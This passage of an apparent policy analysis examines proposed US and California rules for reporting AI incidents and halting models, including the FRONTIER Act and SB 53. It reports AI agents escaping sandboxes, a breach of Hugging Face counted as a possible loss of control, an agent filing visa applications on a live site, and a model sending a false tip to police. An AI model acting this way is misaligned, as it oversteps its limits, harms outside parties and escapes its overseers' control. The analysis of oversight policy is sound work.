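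The difficulty is that the company has to guess what would surprise officials, who know much less about its models than it does. A developer that has seen fifty agents leave their sandboxes may regard another as routine, even though officials have never heard of any of them. Arnold and Llerena expect some kinds of event to become less important to report once officials understand them well. This is sensible if officials keep counting such events, because they should still know if a familiar failure becomes ten times as common.

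Arnold and Llerena address part of this problem by asking legislatures to give an agency narrow rulemaking power. The agency could publish a list of reportable events, add new ones, and remove those it had learned enough about. Companies could then check the list instead of having to predict officials' reactions, so the information test would guide the agency more than the companies. The proposal is a commentary with no legal force, and the number of reports it produced would depend almost entirely on how well the agency drafted its list.

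### Higher thresholds for halting a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The act defines catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53. Anthropic has also proposed a draft federal bill that would make 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage a condition for halting a model.

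The FRONTIER Act sets a much higher threshold for an order than for a report, which makes sense because a mistaken order could do far more harm. The Hugging Face breach would have required a report if it counted as a loss of control, but the damage it did was far too small to justify an order.

The threshold for an order may be lower than it looks, however, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away, so a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon in 2030 could qualify in 2026. A court would probably give some weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent". *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, repeats the definition without clarifying it. Replacing "risk" with "harm" in the definition would remove the ambiguity.

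Procedural limits would make an order less drastic. The Secretary would have to describe the practices that create the danger, the criteria for lifting the order and any corrective action that would remove the danger. An order could apply to one use or one group of users and leave the rest of the service running. Defying an order could bring civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

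Like the federal bill, California's November recommendations would let officials order a shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat. Officials could also order one on evidence of a serious risk of losing human control, with no casualty threshold. An order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate afterwards, according to UA.News.

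CalMatters reports that the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system. It would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI began stopping its test runs on the day it alerted Hugging Face. The larger obstacle was that nobody in the state government knew what was happening, and a power to halt a model is of little use if officials learn about the danger from a press release two days after the company has dealt with it.

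| Proposed wording | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications on a live site | False police tip | What else it would bring in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's "loss-of-control scenario" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any broken instruction, however trivial |
| Federal agencies' "SI control incident" | Yes | Probably | Probably | Disputes over what is "significant" |
| OpenAI's wording, if used for reporting | Yes | No | No | Very little |
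| FRONTIER Act's "loss of control of such model" | Disputed | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly every escape from a sandbox |
| Arnold and Llerena's information test | Yes | Probably | Probably | Depends on the agency's list |
| FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk" | No | No | No | Almost nothing, unless "present" is read literally |

### A short notice first, then stronger measures

These triggers can be combined, so that a low one prompts a short notice and a high one allows the government to intervene. Arnold and Llerena suggest that if rapid reporting would interfere with containing an incident, a company could send a simple notice first, then a full report once the incident was over or officials asked for one. They would require more onerous disclosures only for narrow categories like those in today's laws.

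The full report could answer questions that SB 53's short description leaves open. Arnold and Llerena would want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how the models differed from the ones on sale, how long the company took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. In the Hugging Face case, the answer to the last question would have included the warnings of May and June.

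The FRONTIER Act includes a step between an incident report and an order to halt a model. After an incident, the Under Secretary could require an extra assessment by an independent verification organisation, an outside body licensed to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. This step applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, but every frontier developer would have to report incidents. Officials could therefore receive an alarming report from a smaller company and have no power to order an assessment, though they could still halt its model if the danger were great enough.

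California's recommendations include most of the same parts. They would widen incident reporting, cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and require developers to prove that they can shut down their models in an emergency. Licensed outside bodies would test models against state standards throughout development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations also cover recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The state could cap that practice to reduce the danger before an incident occurs.

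Staff found the compromise of OpenAI's package service on 5 July. If a 48-hour rule had covered it, the notice would have been due on 7 July, the day cybersecurity testing resumed and four days before the breach began. Officials could have asked whether anyone had identified who was responsible before the tests restarted. They might also have received the notice and done nothing. OpenAI's own responders did not connect the compromise with the message board, and an official with a two-page summary would have had less information.

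In their Carnegie study, Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that California's early choices, including how to triage information about incidents, will affect how the state manages AI risks for years. They also conclude that the state will need to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. Their study is advisory.

A reporting deadline does not help if the company has not noticed the event. According to TechRadar, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police, so a 48-hour deadline counted from discovery would have started in late September. The same article reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach involving a government health portal. A duty to monitor agents, such as the one OpenAI requested, would therefore make a short reporting deadline much more useful.

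### Cost, secrecy and the incentive to test

The Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 in 2025 partly because the bill would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", the Los Angeles Times reported. This objection is weaker against reports of what agents have already done. A short notice would cost little, as the earlier worked example showed, and most of the expense would come from the full reports that officials requested.

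Conflicting state rules could add to the cost. If California moves to 48 hours while New York and Illinois stay at 72, a developer would have to meet the shortest deadline and check each event against several lists. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the "biggest danger" of SB 53 is the precedent it sets for more states to legislate. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want a single national standard to prevent this, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

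Confidentiality matters more for early notices than for late ones. A report sent within two days may describe an unfixed software flaw, and criminals would learn where to look if it leaked. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to government staff with a specific need to know, but it would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports, so dozens of offices could hold them. A first notice could leave out technical details and still be useful.

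Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict officials from passing on what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, even though the federal government is usually better placed to act on it. Arnold and Llerena also propose letting officials warn other companies that use the same vulnerable software. About half the incidents in TechRadar's account affected an outside party, and a report kept within one state office would not have helped those victims.

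The third objection is that reporting could discourage developers from testing. A company that looks hard for dangerous behaviour will find more of it, and would have more to report than a careless competitor. SB 53 reduces this problem by exempting deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The FRONTIER Act keeps that exemption but does not extend it to its loss-of-control trigger. If researchers deliberately gave a model the chance to seize control of an isolated test computer, and it did, the company might have to report a loss of control. The bill could exempt events that stay inside an environment built for the experiment, while still covering any that get out.

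Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company could not avoid reporting by testing less. They would also allow companies to combine and anonymise some of their reports. This would help with routine test results, but a regulator could not follow up a serious incident without knowing which company it happened to.

Lawsuits may also discourage developers from reporting, since Rob Bonta's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's admissions about losing control of its agents. A legislature could bar officials from using a prompt report as the basis for a penalty, as the American aviation regulator does for accidental violations that pilots report to NASA. That would be harder to justify if the company had ignored its own warnings.

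### What could become law

The FRONTIER Act was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, that bill and Hawley and Blumenthal's will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to override only those state laws that are less strict, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. These details come from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks.

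California may act sooner. Its legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters, which reported in September that Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session on AI. His September order asked for ways to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, so the drafters will have to decide which incidents that covers. Newsom is about to leave office, so his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, may decide whether to sign a bill.
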